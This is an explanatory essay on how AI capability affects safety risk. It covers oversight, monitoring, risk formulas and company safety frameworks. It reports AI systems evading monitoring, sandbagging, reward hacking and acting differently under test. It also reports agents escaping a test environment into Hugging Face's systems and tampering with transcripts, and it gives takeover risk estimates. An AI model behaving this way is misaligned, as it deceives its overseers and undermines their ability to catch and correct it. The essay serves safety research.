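# AI capability and safety risk: when greater capability helps oversight and when it helps evasion

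## What capability, risk and oversight mean

Greater capability can raise or lower the risk from an AI system. It can make the system more dependable and better at inspecting other systems, but it can also make the system's misbehaviour harder to notice and more harmful. It is hard to say which effect is larger, and the question itself is unclear until terms such as "capable" and "oversight" are defined.

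In September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. According to Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026), Astra performed better than earlier models and was also better at avoiding monitoring. OpenAI says that the model writes out its reasoning less often than its predecessors did, and that nobody designed it to do so. If a new model is better than the last one at everything, including checking other models' work and acting without anyone noticing, does it make the world safer or less safe?

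### From language model to agent

A large language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with a huge number of adjustable values called weights. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers build one in stages. During pretraining, they run enormous amounts of text and other data through the network and adjust the weights when it makes mistakes, such as predicting the wrong next word. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model, which contains a great deal of information about language and the world but is not specialised for any particular task.

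Reinforcement learning is a form of further training in which the model produces outputs and a scoring procedure rewards some and penalises others. Training then adjusts the model's weights to make rewarded outputs more likely. The score may come from people who say which answer they prefer, or from an automatic check of whether a sum is right or a program runs.

No one ever writes the model's behaviour down as rules, and a reward only approximates what its designers want. Bengio and colleagues recount an experiment in which researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that stayed in the same place throughout training. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. The agent could still navigate well, but it had learned the wrong goal.

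Misalignment is when a system acts against what its developers or users intend, other than by honest mistake. If a model gives the wrong date for a battle because it never learned the right one, that is an honest mistake. One form of misalignment is what researchers call reward hacking, where a model scores well on a task by a route its designers did not intend, such as editing a test so that its faulty program passes. Error and misalignment can be hard to tell apart, since an outsider often cannot know whether the model had the right answer available.

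On its own, a model only turns input into output. Developers make it an agent by wrapping it in software that connects it to tools such as a web browser, a memory or a command line. The model writes a command, the software runs it and returns the result, and these steps repeat until the task ends. Agents can browse the internet, write and run code and work with other agents, according to the *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body. Companies also use them to speed up AI research. Unlike a chatbot, whose bad advice does nothing until a person follows it, an agent can carry out its own bad idea before anyone has read it.

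Most leading models also produce written reasoning, or a chain of thought, before they answer. Tekofsky (2025), in *What's your AI thinking?*, compares it to a scratch pad on which the model writes notes to itself. Bengio and colleagues illustrate it with a riddle about something that is dark in the morning light, lives up high until it is ground, and stays dry until it drowns. A model without written reasoning answered "sugar cube" and then defended that answer line by line. A reasoning model considered a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, checked each against the clues, and chose the coffee bean. Anyone who reads its reasoning can see the guesses it rejected as well as its conclusion.

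Overseers value the scratch pad because a model may reveal an intention to misbehave there before it acts. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), by researchers from OpenAI, Redwood Research and elsewhere, describes this as an opportunity for safety, though an imperfect and possibly fragile one. A model can also use unwritten reasoning, which means solving some problems inside the network and leaving no trace in the text, much as a person can multiply 12 by 11 without a pencil. Controllability of reasoning is a separate skill, meaning how well a model can follow an instruction about what its written reasoning shows.

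### Able, inclined, and in a position to

A locksmith has the capability to break into her neighbour's house and steal the bicycle inside, but she has no propensity to do it. Her nephew has the propensity, since he would take the bicycle if he could get in, but he can't pick a lock. The bicycle is safe from both of them until the neighbour goes on holiday and gives the nephew a key so that he can water the plants. The bicycle is now at risk because the nephew has access to it, even though he is no more skilled and no less honest than before.

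The same three terms apply to AI systems:

- Capability is what a system can do when it tries, which researchers usually measure by its performance on tasks.
- Propensity is how often a system does a given thing when it has the chance.
- Access is the set of tools, permissions and freedom to act alone that people have given it.

"Tries" is shorthand here. Bengio and colleagues define the relevant abilities by a system's observable outputs and their effects, and assume nothing about whether it has experiences. They use much the same division to analyse how people could lose control of an AI system. In their account, this would require sufficient capabilities, a harmful propensity and an environment that offers the opportunity. They divide the environment further into the importance of what the system affects, the channels through which it can act, and the actions it is authorised to take.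 For example, a customer service chatbot might run on the same model as an agent with a cloud computing account, but only the agent can rent more computers.

Each of the three needs its own kind of measurement. A model that passes a test of some skill has the skill, but a model that fails may have received a poor prompt or too little computing time. It may also have underperformed in a way that served some goal, which researchers call sandbagging. Bengio and colleagues therefore warn that it is difficult to prove with high confidence that a system *cannot* do something dangerous. Propensity should be measured as a rate, because three incidents in a hundred opportunities indicate a much stronger propensity than three in a million. The rate in one kind of situation may be a poor guide to the rate in another.

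Access is the easiest of the three to find out, because people decide it. They can also change it quickly without changing the model, so a safety judgement about a model with few permissions does not apply to the same model with many. Regulators have begun to take account of this. According to Georgetown University's CSET, the European Union's code of practice for AI developers requires companies to consider a model's propensities and "affordances", a near-synonym for access, as well as its capabilities.

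Risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity. Risk depends on capability, propensity and access, and on the chance that somebody catches misbehaviour in time.

### Oversight before, during and after use

Oversight means all the ways people find out what a system does and stop it. *Loss of Oversight* divides it into audits before deployment, monitoring during operation and investigation after an incident. Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues interviewed 25 experts for the report, which AISI published in May 2026. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* lists four possible sources of evidence: the network's internal activations (the numbers that pass through it as it computes), its written reasoning, its actions, and the messages that agents send one another.

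An audit tests a model for bad tendencies before release. Its main evidence is how the model behaves in situations arranged by testers, including honeypots, which give the model a tempting chance to misbehave. Auditors can add "white-box" evidence from the model's activations, for instance by using a probe, a simple detector that looks for a particular signal in them. Relying on the behavioural evidence means assuming that the model will act the same way in use as it does in the test. That assumption may fail if the model recognises that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness. Apollo Research (2026) points out that a model that can deceive and knows it is being tested may look harmless during evaluation and behave differently in use. The experts whom AISI interviewed disagreed about whether honeypots yield meaningful evidence at all.

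Monitoring means reviewing a system's actions or reasoning while it works. The monitor can be a person or a program, and is now commonly another AI model, partly because agents produce more activity than people can read. *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reports that companies, outside organisations and governments all use such monitors. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) describes AI monitors as the main oversight of agents inside AI companies, and notes that developers often build them from their own internal models. The new model in the opening question may therefore be used as a monitor as well as being monitored itself.

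A monitor's ability to catch harmful acts depends on the information it has access to. Monitoring only actions works well when the harmful act looks harmful, such as deleting a customer database, but less well when it looks like ordinary work, such as a slightly skewed analysis in a research project. In those cases, the model's written reasoning may be the only clue. Companies can combine several sources of information. The system in OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) starts with probes on activations, followed by a model-based reviewer, further automated investigation and finally a response by people.

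Monitorability is how well a monitor can tell what a system is doing from the evidence the system leaves. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) describe an agent as more monitorable if a monitor is more likely to catch it when it misbehaves. The US standards agency NIST (2026) also wants monitoring after deployment to confirm that a system works reliably in real conditions and to find unexpected consequences of using it in a new setting.

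Investigation begins after something has gone wrong and relies on records. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke out of their test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026), investigators from METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI and worked mainly from about 1,300 transcripts and a message board the agents had used. They could not question the main model involved. The agents had also tampered with some of the evidence. METR found small successful alterations in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated and could not rule out better ones it had missed.

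In its account of the break-in, OpenAI said that its system for monitoring written reasoning would have raised the alarm more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face, had it been running. Evasion here means misbehaviour that oversight fails to notice, whether or not the system meant to hide it, so this unwatched activity counts. Evasion can therefore rise because systems become more skilful or because overseers aren't looking, and the two causes need different remedies. Researchers call the abilities a model would need to misbehave for long without anyone noticing "covert capabilities".

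Oversight involves an overseer, which does the checking, and an overseen system. The capability gap is how much more capable the overseen system is than its overseer. Scalable oversight is the search for methods that let weaker overseers supervise stronger systems. AISI's *Benchmark Design and Evaluation* links it to tasks that people struggle to judge because they lack expertise, money or time. Taylor notes that oversight in AISI's sense is less demanding than scalable oversight, which has to be robust enough for training systems beyond human ability.

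### More capable at what?

A relation between two quantities is monotonic if, as one increases, the other either never falls or never rises. A taxi fare is monotonic in distance because an extra mile never makes the ride cheaper. The benefit of a medicine is not monotonic in the dose, because a medicine that helps at a low dose can kill at a high one. Risk would rise monotonically with capability if, other things equal, the more capable of any two systems were always at least as risky as the other, and it would fall monotonically if the more capable system were always at most as risky. Saying flatly that smarter AI is more dangerous, or that it is safer, is a strong claim of this kind, because a single pair of systems that goes the other way is enough to refute it.

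The definition also assumes that we can rank systems from less to more capable, which we often cannot do. Bengio and colleagues call the abilities of current systems "jagged" and doubt that any single metric can capture them. In one study they cite, models correctly answered 79% of questions about everyday culture in the United States but only 12% of those about Ethiopian culture. If model A writes better code and model B is more persuasive, neither is simply more capable, and averaging their benchmark scores hides the difference.

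The capabilities on that list affect oversight in different ways. Coding skill helps a monitor spot planted flaws and helps an overseen system plant them. Persuasion matters most where the overseer has to rely on the system's own explanations. The ability to reason without writing the steps down seems to help an overseen system more than a monitor, because it lets the system do more without leaving text to read, while a monitor loses little by writing its reasoning down.

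These skills can also grow for different reasons. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that unwritten reasoning improved as base models became better at predicting text, and with some changes to the network's design. Controllability of reasoning could increase with reinforcement learning and with training on text generated by other models. Putting more effort into one stage of training may therefore change one skill and leave the other roughly the same.

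A model's performance on a task depends partly on how much computing it may use while it works, so two models can reach the same score in different ways. *Monitoring Monitorability*, an OpenAI paper, compared a larger model that reasons briefly with a smaller one that reasons at length. The two can be equally capable, but the smaller model is easier to monitor and takes more computing to run.

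## How risk can rise, fall or turn as capability grows

A more capable system may get more work to do, misbehave less often, escape notice more often and do more damage when it does. To see what these changes add up to, it helps to write the expected harm (the average over all the ways events might turn out) as a product:

expected harm = number of tasks × chance of a harmful attempt × chance that oversight misses it × damage if missed

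or, in symbols, R = N × a × m × D.

The attempt rate, a, is a propensity, measured as the share of tasks on which the system does something harmful that its developers and users did not want. Calling the action an attempt does not imply intent. For example, an agent makes an attempt if it gets a test to pass by deleting files its user needed. The miss rate, m, is the share of attempts that oversight fails to stop in time, and D is the average damage per missed attempt.

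An alert can come too late to prevent damage. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes monitoring that should raise an alert within 30 minutes of flagging something worrying. For the most serious alerts, staff then have another 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false, and the company expects them to pause the activity if they can't. An agent can do a lot in an hour, and any damage it does in that time should count as "missed", even though the monitor worked.

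Because the four factors multiply, their growth rates add. Taking the logarithm of the formula and differentiating with respect to capability gives

R′/R = N′/N + a′/a + m′/m + D′/D

where the prime marks the rate of change as capability rises. Each term is the proportional growth of one factor, so risk rises exactly when the four growth rates sum to more than zero. Suppose a small improvement to a model cuts attempts by 3%, raises the miss rate by 2% and raises damage by 2%, while the number of tasks stays the same. The rates sum to plus 1%, and risk goes up by about that much. For large steps, adding percentages gives the wrong answer and one has to multiply. If attempts halve and the miss rate rises by 60%, the percentages sum to plus 10, but risk falls by a fifth, because 0.5 × 1.6 is 0.8.

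### A better-behaved model that is riskier

Suppose two models each do a million tasks. Model A makes 1,000 harmful attempts, overseers miss 2% of them, and each missed attempt does 1 unit of damage, for a total of 20 units. Model B is more capable. It makes only 100 harmful attempts, but overseers miss 10% of them and each missed attempt does 5 units of damage, for a total of 50. Model B is therefore 2.5 times riskier, even though it makes a tenth as many harmful attempts. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview is a real case of the same pattern.

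B's developer can lower B's total by improving oversight. If that brings the miss rate back down to 2%, the total falls to 10 units, half of A's. The two totals are equal when overseers miss 4% of B's attempts. Which model is safer therefore depends on who oversees them and how well.

The comparison is also per million tasks, and people tend to give better models more work. If B does three million tasks for every million that A does, then even at a 2% miss rate B causes 30 units of harm, while A causes 20.

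Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, compare capability with control directly by defining a "capability–control gap", G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t). C_AI(t) represents the consequential capabilities of AI systems at time t. C_control(t) represents the combined ability of developers, institutions, governments and technical safeguards to evaluate, monitor, constrain and interrupt what those systems do. This gap is broader than the capability gap between an overseen system and its overseer because it includes whole institutions.

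Subtracting one quantity from the other only makes sense if both are on the same scale, and the paper states that "No common scale is calibrated here." Rescaling two unrelated indices to run from 0 to 1 wouldn't make them comparable. Even with a proper scale, a widening gap might leave an adequate margin of safety, and a constant gap might have been unsafe all along. The four-factor formula avoids part of this difficulty, because one can at least try to count tasks, attempts and misses. Damage still needs a unit, though, and there is no obvious way to measure a leaked database and a death in the same one.

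Sienicki and Sienicki also object to multiplying capability, autonomy, access and other factors together in one universal equation, because different harms come about in different ways. Their objection applies to the four-factor formula too. Suppose (again with invented numbers) that a model makes 90 petty attempts, of which overseers miss 1%, at 1 unit of damage each, and 10 serious ones, of which they miss half, at 20 units each. The expected harm is about 101 units, nearly all of it from the serious attempts. Averaged over all 100 attempts, the miss rate is 5.9% and the damage is 2.9 units, and multiplying these by the number of attempts gives only about 17 units. That is too low by a factor of six, because the attempts that do the most damage are also the ones overseers miss most often. Working out each kind of harm separately and then adding the results avoids this error.

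### When the curve turns

Under the formula, risk can rise, fall or change direction as capability grows. The table below uses illustrative numbers for an imaginary series of models at five increasing levels of capability, each doing a million tasks.

| Capability level | Harmful attempts | Miss rate | Damage per miss | Risk | Risk if attempts stop falling at 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1% | 1 | 10 | 10 |
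| 2 | 500 | 5% | 2 | 50 | 50 |
| 3 | 200 | 20% | 5 | 200 | 200 |
| 4 | 50 | 20% | 10 | 100 | 400 |
| 5 | 10 | 20% | 20 | 40 | 800 |

At first, the miss rate and damage grow much faster than attempts shrink, and risk rises twentyfold in two steps. After level 3, the miss rate holds steady. Damage still doubles at each step, but attempts fall to a quarter and then to a fifth of what they were, so risk falls.

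In the last column, attempts stop falling at 200 and everything else stays the same. Risk then doubles with every step. The two columns are identical up to level 3, so even a developer who had measured everything perfectly until then couldn't tell which one the next model would follow.

The steady miss rate is also an assumption. It makes sense if overseers improve as fast as the systems they watch, but they may not. If the miss rate instead rose to 60% at level 4 and 100% at level 5, with attempts falling as in the main case, risk would run 10, 50, 200, 300, 200. The peak would be later and higher, but there would still be one, because a miss rate can't go above 100%. Going from 1% to 100% multiplies risk by a hundred, but after that the miss rate can't raise it any further. The amount of work AI systems do and the damage they could cause have much more room to grow. In the long run, then,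 risk falls only if attempts fall faster than use and potential damage grow.

Risk could also follow a U shape, falling at first and rising later. This might happen if early improvements mostly make a model better at following instructions while it has too little access to do much harm. Wider access can also make risk jump suddenly by raising the damage factor. Risk would always rise or always fall with capability only if the sum of the four growth rates had the same sign at every capability level.

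If risk peaks and then falls as capability grows, further gains in capability lower the risk for developers who are already past the peak. Developers who start before it have to get through the riskiest levels first, and in the table the worst level is twenty times as risky as the one they started from.

### The case that risk rises

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, expects risk to rise steeply. In *Why do misalignment risks increase as AIs get more capable?* (April 2025), he separates three channels that people often conflate.

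Greenblatt thinks the chance of "egregious" misalignment rises with capability. In such cases, a model strategically deceives its developers and works against them, and they neither detect this nor train it out. He expects future models to become better at reasoning without writing it down, to get more of their ability from reinforcement learning on long tasks, and to be more likely to carry their thinking from step to step as numbers that people can't read. He thinks each of these changes makes egregious misalignment more likely.

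Greater capability also affects risk by changing how models are used. Companies keep today's models away from the highest-stakes work mostly because the models aren't good enough for it, and people check the output where a mistake would be serious. Once models are good enough, running them autonomously, at massive scale and with wide permissions will be very productive. The models will then have many more opportunities to do harm, including better ones than they have now.

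Finally, more capable models are better at causing harm. In ordinary use, such a model could slowly undermine a company's computer security or carefully sabotage its safety research. It would also have a better chance of escaping its developer's control. Greenblatt adds that after escaping, a system trying to take over would still have to out-compete humanity, which is hard even if the company that built it was as reckless as possible.

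In the formula, greater misalignment raises the attempt rate. Wider use raises the number of tasks, the damage (through broader permissions) and the miss rate (through thinner checking). Greater skill at sabotage and escape also raises damage and the miss rate. On this account, all four factors grow, so risk can only rise.

The attempt rate needs careful interpretation because Greenblatt is talking about the chance that a whole model is misaligned. A 5% chance that every copy of a model is working against its developers is different from a model that misbehaves on 5% of its tasks, although the expected number of attempts could be the same. When a model misbehaves on some of its tasks, the failures are scattered and a developer can learn from them. A model with a 5% chance of being misaligned probably has nothing wrong with it, but if it is misaligned, the problem affects every copy at once.

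Greenblatt also estimates the total risk at three levels of capability. He guesses that, if nobody takes special measures, AIs that speed up AI research and development threefold pose risks about as bad as a 0.25% chance of an AI takeover. The figure rises to 5% for AIs that speed it up tenfold, and to 25% for AIs that are just able to automate it fully. "As bad as" means that one should be willing to swap the risks for that chance of takeover, so each figure also includes lesser harms, converted into an equivalent chance of takeover.

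"Unmitigated" here means that the company makes no specific effort against misalignment that isn't obvious, though it still does whatever is useful for other reasons. The estimates therefore assume that the miss rate stays where ordinary commercial practice leaves it. They are best read as a measure of how much risk safeguards need to remove. To hold the risk at 0.25% all the way to full automation, countermeasures would have to remove 99% of it.

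These are Greenblatt's own guesses, which he calls very uncertain and sensitive to the exact properties of the systems. He thinks risk would be substantially lower if models kept reasoning in text people can read. He also expects egregious misalignment to become plausible (more than 5% likely) well before the overall risk is high, because a misaligned model with little power and few permissions can't do much. This is a good reason to consider the channels separately. A developer may find clear evidence that a model has bad propensities while the product of all four factors is still small, or may find no such evidence for a model whose wide use has already made that product large.

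The attempt rate is the weakest part of the argument. In both of the invented examples above, attempts fell as capability rose, and in the table they eventually fell fast enough to reverse the trend. If the same happens with real models, wider use and greater power won't be enough to determine whether risk rises. Greenblatt's side replies that attempts and misses aren't independent. During training, people and automatic graders reward whatever looks good. When a model becomes too capable for them to judge, they will sometimes reward misbehaviour they fail to notice, and training will then produce more of it. A high miss rate during training can therefore lead to a high attempt rate after release.

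### The safety tax

Another line of thought concerns the "safety tax", the money, time or performance that developers must give up to make a system safe as well as capable. Some of this tax is already visible at OpenAI, which estimates that its expanded monitoring uses about 20% as much computing as the model runs it covers. In the summer of 2026 the company also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment while it tightened security, and in August its largest planned training run was still on hold.

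On one account, the "safety tax", meaning the extra effort and resources needed to make AI safe, starts low, peaks and then falls as AI improves. Systems about as clever as people have few ways to threaten humanity. They would struggle to build an independent power base, or to secretly assemble the computing and organisation that a leading AI laboratory needs. One could try to hide inside an existing laboratory and steer its work, but the staff would be looking for that. The tax peaks when systems are moderately superhuman and can do great harm, but the science of making them safe is still immature. When the technology is mature, researchers may know how to build a mind that is designed to think safely and needs little supervision, and they would also have had a lot of practice.

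Unlike most dangerous technologies, AI can help with research into its own safety. It can also help with research that makes AI more capable. The safety tax falls if automation speeds up safety research more than capability research, and rises if the reverse is true. AI might also help rival companies or countries reach and verify agreements, which wouldn't lower the tax but would make them more able to pay it.

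The tax differs from the risk. Risk can stay low throughout if everyone accepts a high tax, and it can be high if nobody accepts even a small one. In terms of the four factors, the account assumes that the difficulty of gaining power at first limits the damage an AI system can do. It then assumes that damage becomes very large and remains so, and that safety research eventually drives the attempt rate down faster than use and damage grow. This is the main case in the table. The last column shows the result if safety research stalls and the attempt rate stops falling at some low level.

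One reason to expect capability research to pull ahead of safety research, at least for a while, is that it's much easier to score. Automated research needs a clear score, such as the number of benchmark questions a model gets right, and there is no equally good score for whether a system would betray us if it had the chance. Deciding which safety research is worth doing may also take a kind of philosophical judgement that AI systems could be slow to acquire, since they learn fastest where answers are plainly right or wrong. Strongly superhuman systems might have that judgement or be able to invent better scores, but that would offer little help in the middle period, when the tax is highest.

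I find it hard to see how

 anyone could rely on falling costs without first trusting the systems that do the research. Sabotage of safety research is one of the dangers on Greenblatt's list, and a misaligned model that does most of a company's safety work has every opportunity for it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) raises the same problem. Once AI can automate AI research, the policy notes, AI systems may be doing much of the analysis behind a company's risk assessments. Assessors should then consider carefully whether those systems have manipulated the evidence. So whether safety research gets cheaper depends partly on how well people can oversee the systems that carry it out.

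### Thresholds in company safety frameworks

AI companies have mostly treated risk as a series of steps. Anthropic (2026) describes the principle behind its first policy, of September 2023, as "if-then" commitments: if a model passed a certain capability level, such as being able to help people make biological weapons, the company should introduce stricter safeguards. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* sets two levels. "High" capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm and requires sufficient safeguards before deployment. "Critical" capability could create new routes and requires safeguards during development as well. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, Astra is the first model the company has placed at the Critical level for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them,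 without a person guiding each step.

A threshold of this kind is based on the damage factor, on the assumption that capability mainly determines how much harm is possible and that safeguards will handle attempts and misses once a model crosses the threshold. This works well for Model B, whose greater capability would trigger extra safeguards. But a third model with exactly A's capability could make ten times as many harmful attempts, or do ten times as much work. It would be ten times as risky as A, yet a pure capability threshold would put both models in the same category.

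In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the published frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Total scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic. Ten of the companies tracked little besides model capabilities, and scored 10% or less for monitoring changes in risk from outside the model, such as attackers becoming more skilled. None of the twelve expressed the risk it would tolerate as severity multiplied by probability, or set a measurable target for its deployment safeguards, such as a maximum rate at which users may get past them. NVIDIA came closest to the four-factor formula, defining risk as "likelihood x severity x observability", but didn't seem to connect this definition to any particular scenario.

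These are scores for documents, and a company may do more or less than it writes down. Some of the frameworks have also changed since. But the complaint about missing numbers is widely shared. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also finds that frameworks typically lack explicit numerical risk thresholds, unlike risk management in aviation or nuclear power.

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) adds two criticisms. Companies often leave it unclear whether a threshold concerns a model's raw capability or its capability in particular circumstances, such as when an expert attacker uses it. Many also judge a new model by how much risk it adds to that of existing AI systems, which can make rising danger look normal. In a hypothetical case where each release is 10% riskier than the one before, no single step looks alarming, but ten releases multiply the risk by about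 2.6.

A more basic difficulty is knowing when a model has reached a threshold. Anthropic found its pre-set capability levels "far more ambiguous than we anticipated." Its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can't argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing those tests doesn't show that the risk is high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were still ambiguous, and such studies take so long that stronger models are available by the time they finish.

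Partly for this reason, newer frameworks cover more of these factors. Anthropic's current policy, in force since July 2026, sets "capability or usage" thresholds. The misalignment threshold applies to systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that have a moderate capacity for autonomous action and subterfuge. Reliance affects the number of tasks, access affects the damage, and subterfuge affects the miss rate. The attempt rate is not part of the threshold, but it matters afterwards, when a developer arguing that the system is safe can include evidence that the model lacks the propensity to deceive or sabotage. Anthropic also publishes risk reports on how these factors fit together.

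OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* defines its tiers for loss of control by both skill and stealth. A model in the middle tier matches a human expert on long, complex tasks and can reliably evade detection, including by monitors that read its written reasoning. In the top tier, both abilities are greater. This assumes that they rise together, but a model could be an excellent programmer and easy to monitor, or a mediocre one that leaves little trace of its reasoning. It isn't clear which tier either would belong in. OpenAI calls most of these tiers exploratory.

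In August 2026, after its agents had broken into Hugging Face, OpenAI said it needed to go beyond its existing framework. It now describes three safeguards. Alignment makes harmful actions less likely, monitoring detects them so that people can respond, and security limits what a system can reach. These reduce the attempt rate, the miss rate and the damage, respectively. Only the number of tasks has no safeguard of its own. OpenAI expects that models will soon do most security work and that all three safeguards will therefore grow stronger as models do, which is a hopeful assumption about growth rates.

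In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published that September, OpenAI argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, a comprehensive argument about the risk, backed by evidence, but OpenAI treats such rigour as an aspiration for now. The four factors fit more naturally into a safety case than into a threshold, because the author of a safety case has to argue about the risk as a whole. A safety case also needs estimates of all four factors, and the optimistic and pessimistic curves differ most on the attempt rate.

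## Do more capable models misbehave less often?

In their developers' tests, the newest AI models misbehave less often than most earlier ones, but some models have behaved worse than earlier, less capable ones. It is unclear how much of the improvement comes from capability, because developers usually also change how they train a model when they make it more capable.

The question concerns the attempt rate, the factor that largely decides whether risk eventually turns down.

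### Tasks on which larger models did worse

The first research on this question, in the early 2020s, often compared models of the same design with different numbers of weights. Larger models did better at almost everything. The exceptions, where performance falls as models grow, became known as inverse scaling.

In a well-known early case, the largest models were generally the least truthful on TruthfulQA, a benchmark that Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans released in 2021. It consists of 817 questions that some people get wrong because of a superstition or misconception, such as what happens if you break a mirror. People answered 94% of the questions truthfully, and the best model answered 58% truthfully. A model learns by predicting what people write, and people often write that a broken mirror brings seven years' bad luck. A larger model has learned the superstition and repeats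 it, while a small one is likely to reply with something vague or irrelevant, which isn't false.

The Inverse Scaling Prize offered money for more examples of tasks on which larger models do worse, and Ian McKenzie and colleagues described the eleven winning tasks in 2023. In one, the model must give the first digit of pi after pi is redefined as 462. Larger models were more likely to answer 3 instead of 4. In another, the model must write a familiar saying with a different last word, and larger models more often gave the usual ending.

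Jason Wei and colleagues at Google had by then rerun the tasks on bigger models, the largest of which took about five times as much computing to train as any in the contest. In *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022), they reported that only four of the eleven tasks still showed inverse scaling. On six others, performance fell at first and then rose again. They attributed this to many of the tasks containing an easier task that resembles the real one. For example, when a multiple-choice question contains a "not", a small model guesses, while a medium-sized model answers as if the "not" weren't there and so does worse than guessing. A large model takes the "not" into account.

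These models were weak by today's standards, none of them worked as an agent, and most of the tasks measure honest mistakes, which don't count as misalignment. But the shape of the curves carries over to the attempt rate. A researcher who had only the small and medium-sized models would have predicted that the large ones would do even worse, and would have been wrong on six of the eleven tasks.

### Safety scores that rise with capability

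By 2024, some researchers worried instead that safety scores were improving too easily. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Richard Ren and colleagues gave each of dozens of models a single capability score based on its results on standard capability tests, then measured how closely the models' results on safety tests followed that score. TruthfulQA results followed it closely, with more capable models now giving more truthful answers, the reverse of the 2021 result. Scores on ETHICS, a test of moral judgement, also rose with capability. More capable models did worse on a test of knowledge useful for making weapons, where knowing less counts as safer. Some other tests, including one for social bias, had a much weaker link with capability.

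The title is a warning against presenting ordinary gains in capability as progress on safety. If a safety test mostly tracks capability, a company that reports a better score on it adds little information to what its capability results already show.

TruthfulQA and ETHICS mostly measure whether a model *knows* the right answer, and a model can know the right answer and still misbehave. The close link therefore doesn't necessarily mean that models become safer as they become more capable. To learn about propensity, researchers have to watch what a model does when it has a chance to misbehave, and most of the evidence of that kind is more recent.

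### The Hot Mess paper

A falling failure rate also doesn't show whether the remaining failures are scattered or come from a model consistently pursuing the wrong goal. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) tried to measure which kind of failure becomes more common as models improve and tasks get harder.

They ran the same model on the same task many times and split its average error into two parts:

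error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average answer lies from the right one, and variance is how much its answers scatter around their own average. The share of the error that comes from scatter is the "error incoherence":

error incoherence = variance ÷ error

It runs from 0, when the model makes the same mistake every time, to 1, when its mistakes have no consistent direction.

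Suppose a model has to pay a £100 bill, and in two test runs it pays £110 and £130. Its average payment is £120, so the bias is 20 and the bias squared is 400. Each payment is £10 away from the average, so the variance is 100. The total error is 500, and the incoherence, which is the variance's share of that error, is 100 ÷ 500, or 20%. A better model pays £95 and £115. Its average is £105, so the bias squared is only 25, while the variance is still 100. The total error falls to 125, but the incoherence rises to 80%. The better model's payments vary as much as the first model's, and its incoherence is higher only because its bias is smaller.

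Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Qwen3, a family of open models in several sizes. The tasks included:

- graduate-level science questions and general-knowledge questions, both multiple choice;
- real software faults, for which the model had to write a repair that passed a set of automatic tests;
- questions about AI risk, such as whether the model would accept changes to its own training objectives.

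For most tasks, they collected at least 30 answers to each question. For the multiple-choice questions, they replaced squared distances with a measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are. The logic is the same, and other versions of the split gave similar results.

The clearest finding, from Hägele and colleagues, is that models' errors were more incoherent on questions they reasoned about for longer, in every setting. Incoherence also rose with the number of actions an agent took. Harder questions tend to get longer reasoning, so the researchers also compared each model's answers to the same question, splitting them at the median length for that question. The longer answers were about as accurate as the shorter ones, but their errors were much more incoherent.

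Telling a model to reason for longer, by contrast, improved accuracy and slightly reduced incoherence in every model except Sonnet 4. Hägele and colleagues think that a larger reasoning budget probably gives a model more room to notice its errors and backtrack. Averaging many answers also reduced incoherence, because it divided variance by the number of answers and left bias unchanged. If the better agent in the bill example averaged four runs before paying, its variance would drop from 100 to 25 and its incoherence from 80% to 50%, but averaging can't correct a payment the agent has already sent.

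The effect of size was mixed. Within the Qwen3 family, larger models made fewer errors of both kinds. Their errors also became less incoherent on easy questions but more incoherent on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. In a separate experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small networks of various sizes to imitate an algorithm that steps towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the networks grew, bias fell much faster than variance, which means that greater size helped them learn the right target more than it helped them reach it reliably. The paper also draws on an earlier survey in which one group ranked animals, people, organisations and AI models by intelligence and another ranked them by coherence. Those ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent.

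Hägele and colleagues conclude that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a goal nobody chose. They imagine an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, causing a meltdown.

Hägele and colleagues make one large exception, for bias that comes from the training objective itself. Part of a model's bias is its departure from that objective, which greater capability may shrink. Another part is the gap between the objective and what its designers wanted, which capability does nothing to close. A model that has perfectly learned to maximize its score under a badly designed scoring procedure will do the wrong thing every time. Hägele and colleagues think their tasks had no meaningful gap, but they worry that where one exists, it would come to dominate. They conclude that reward hacking deserves relatively more attention.

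### What the critics said

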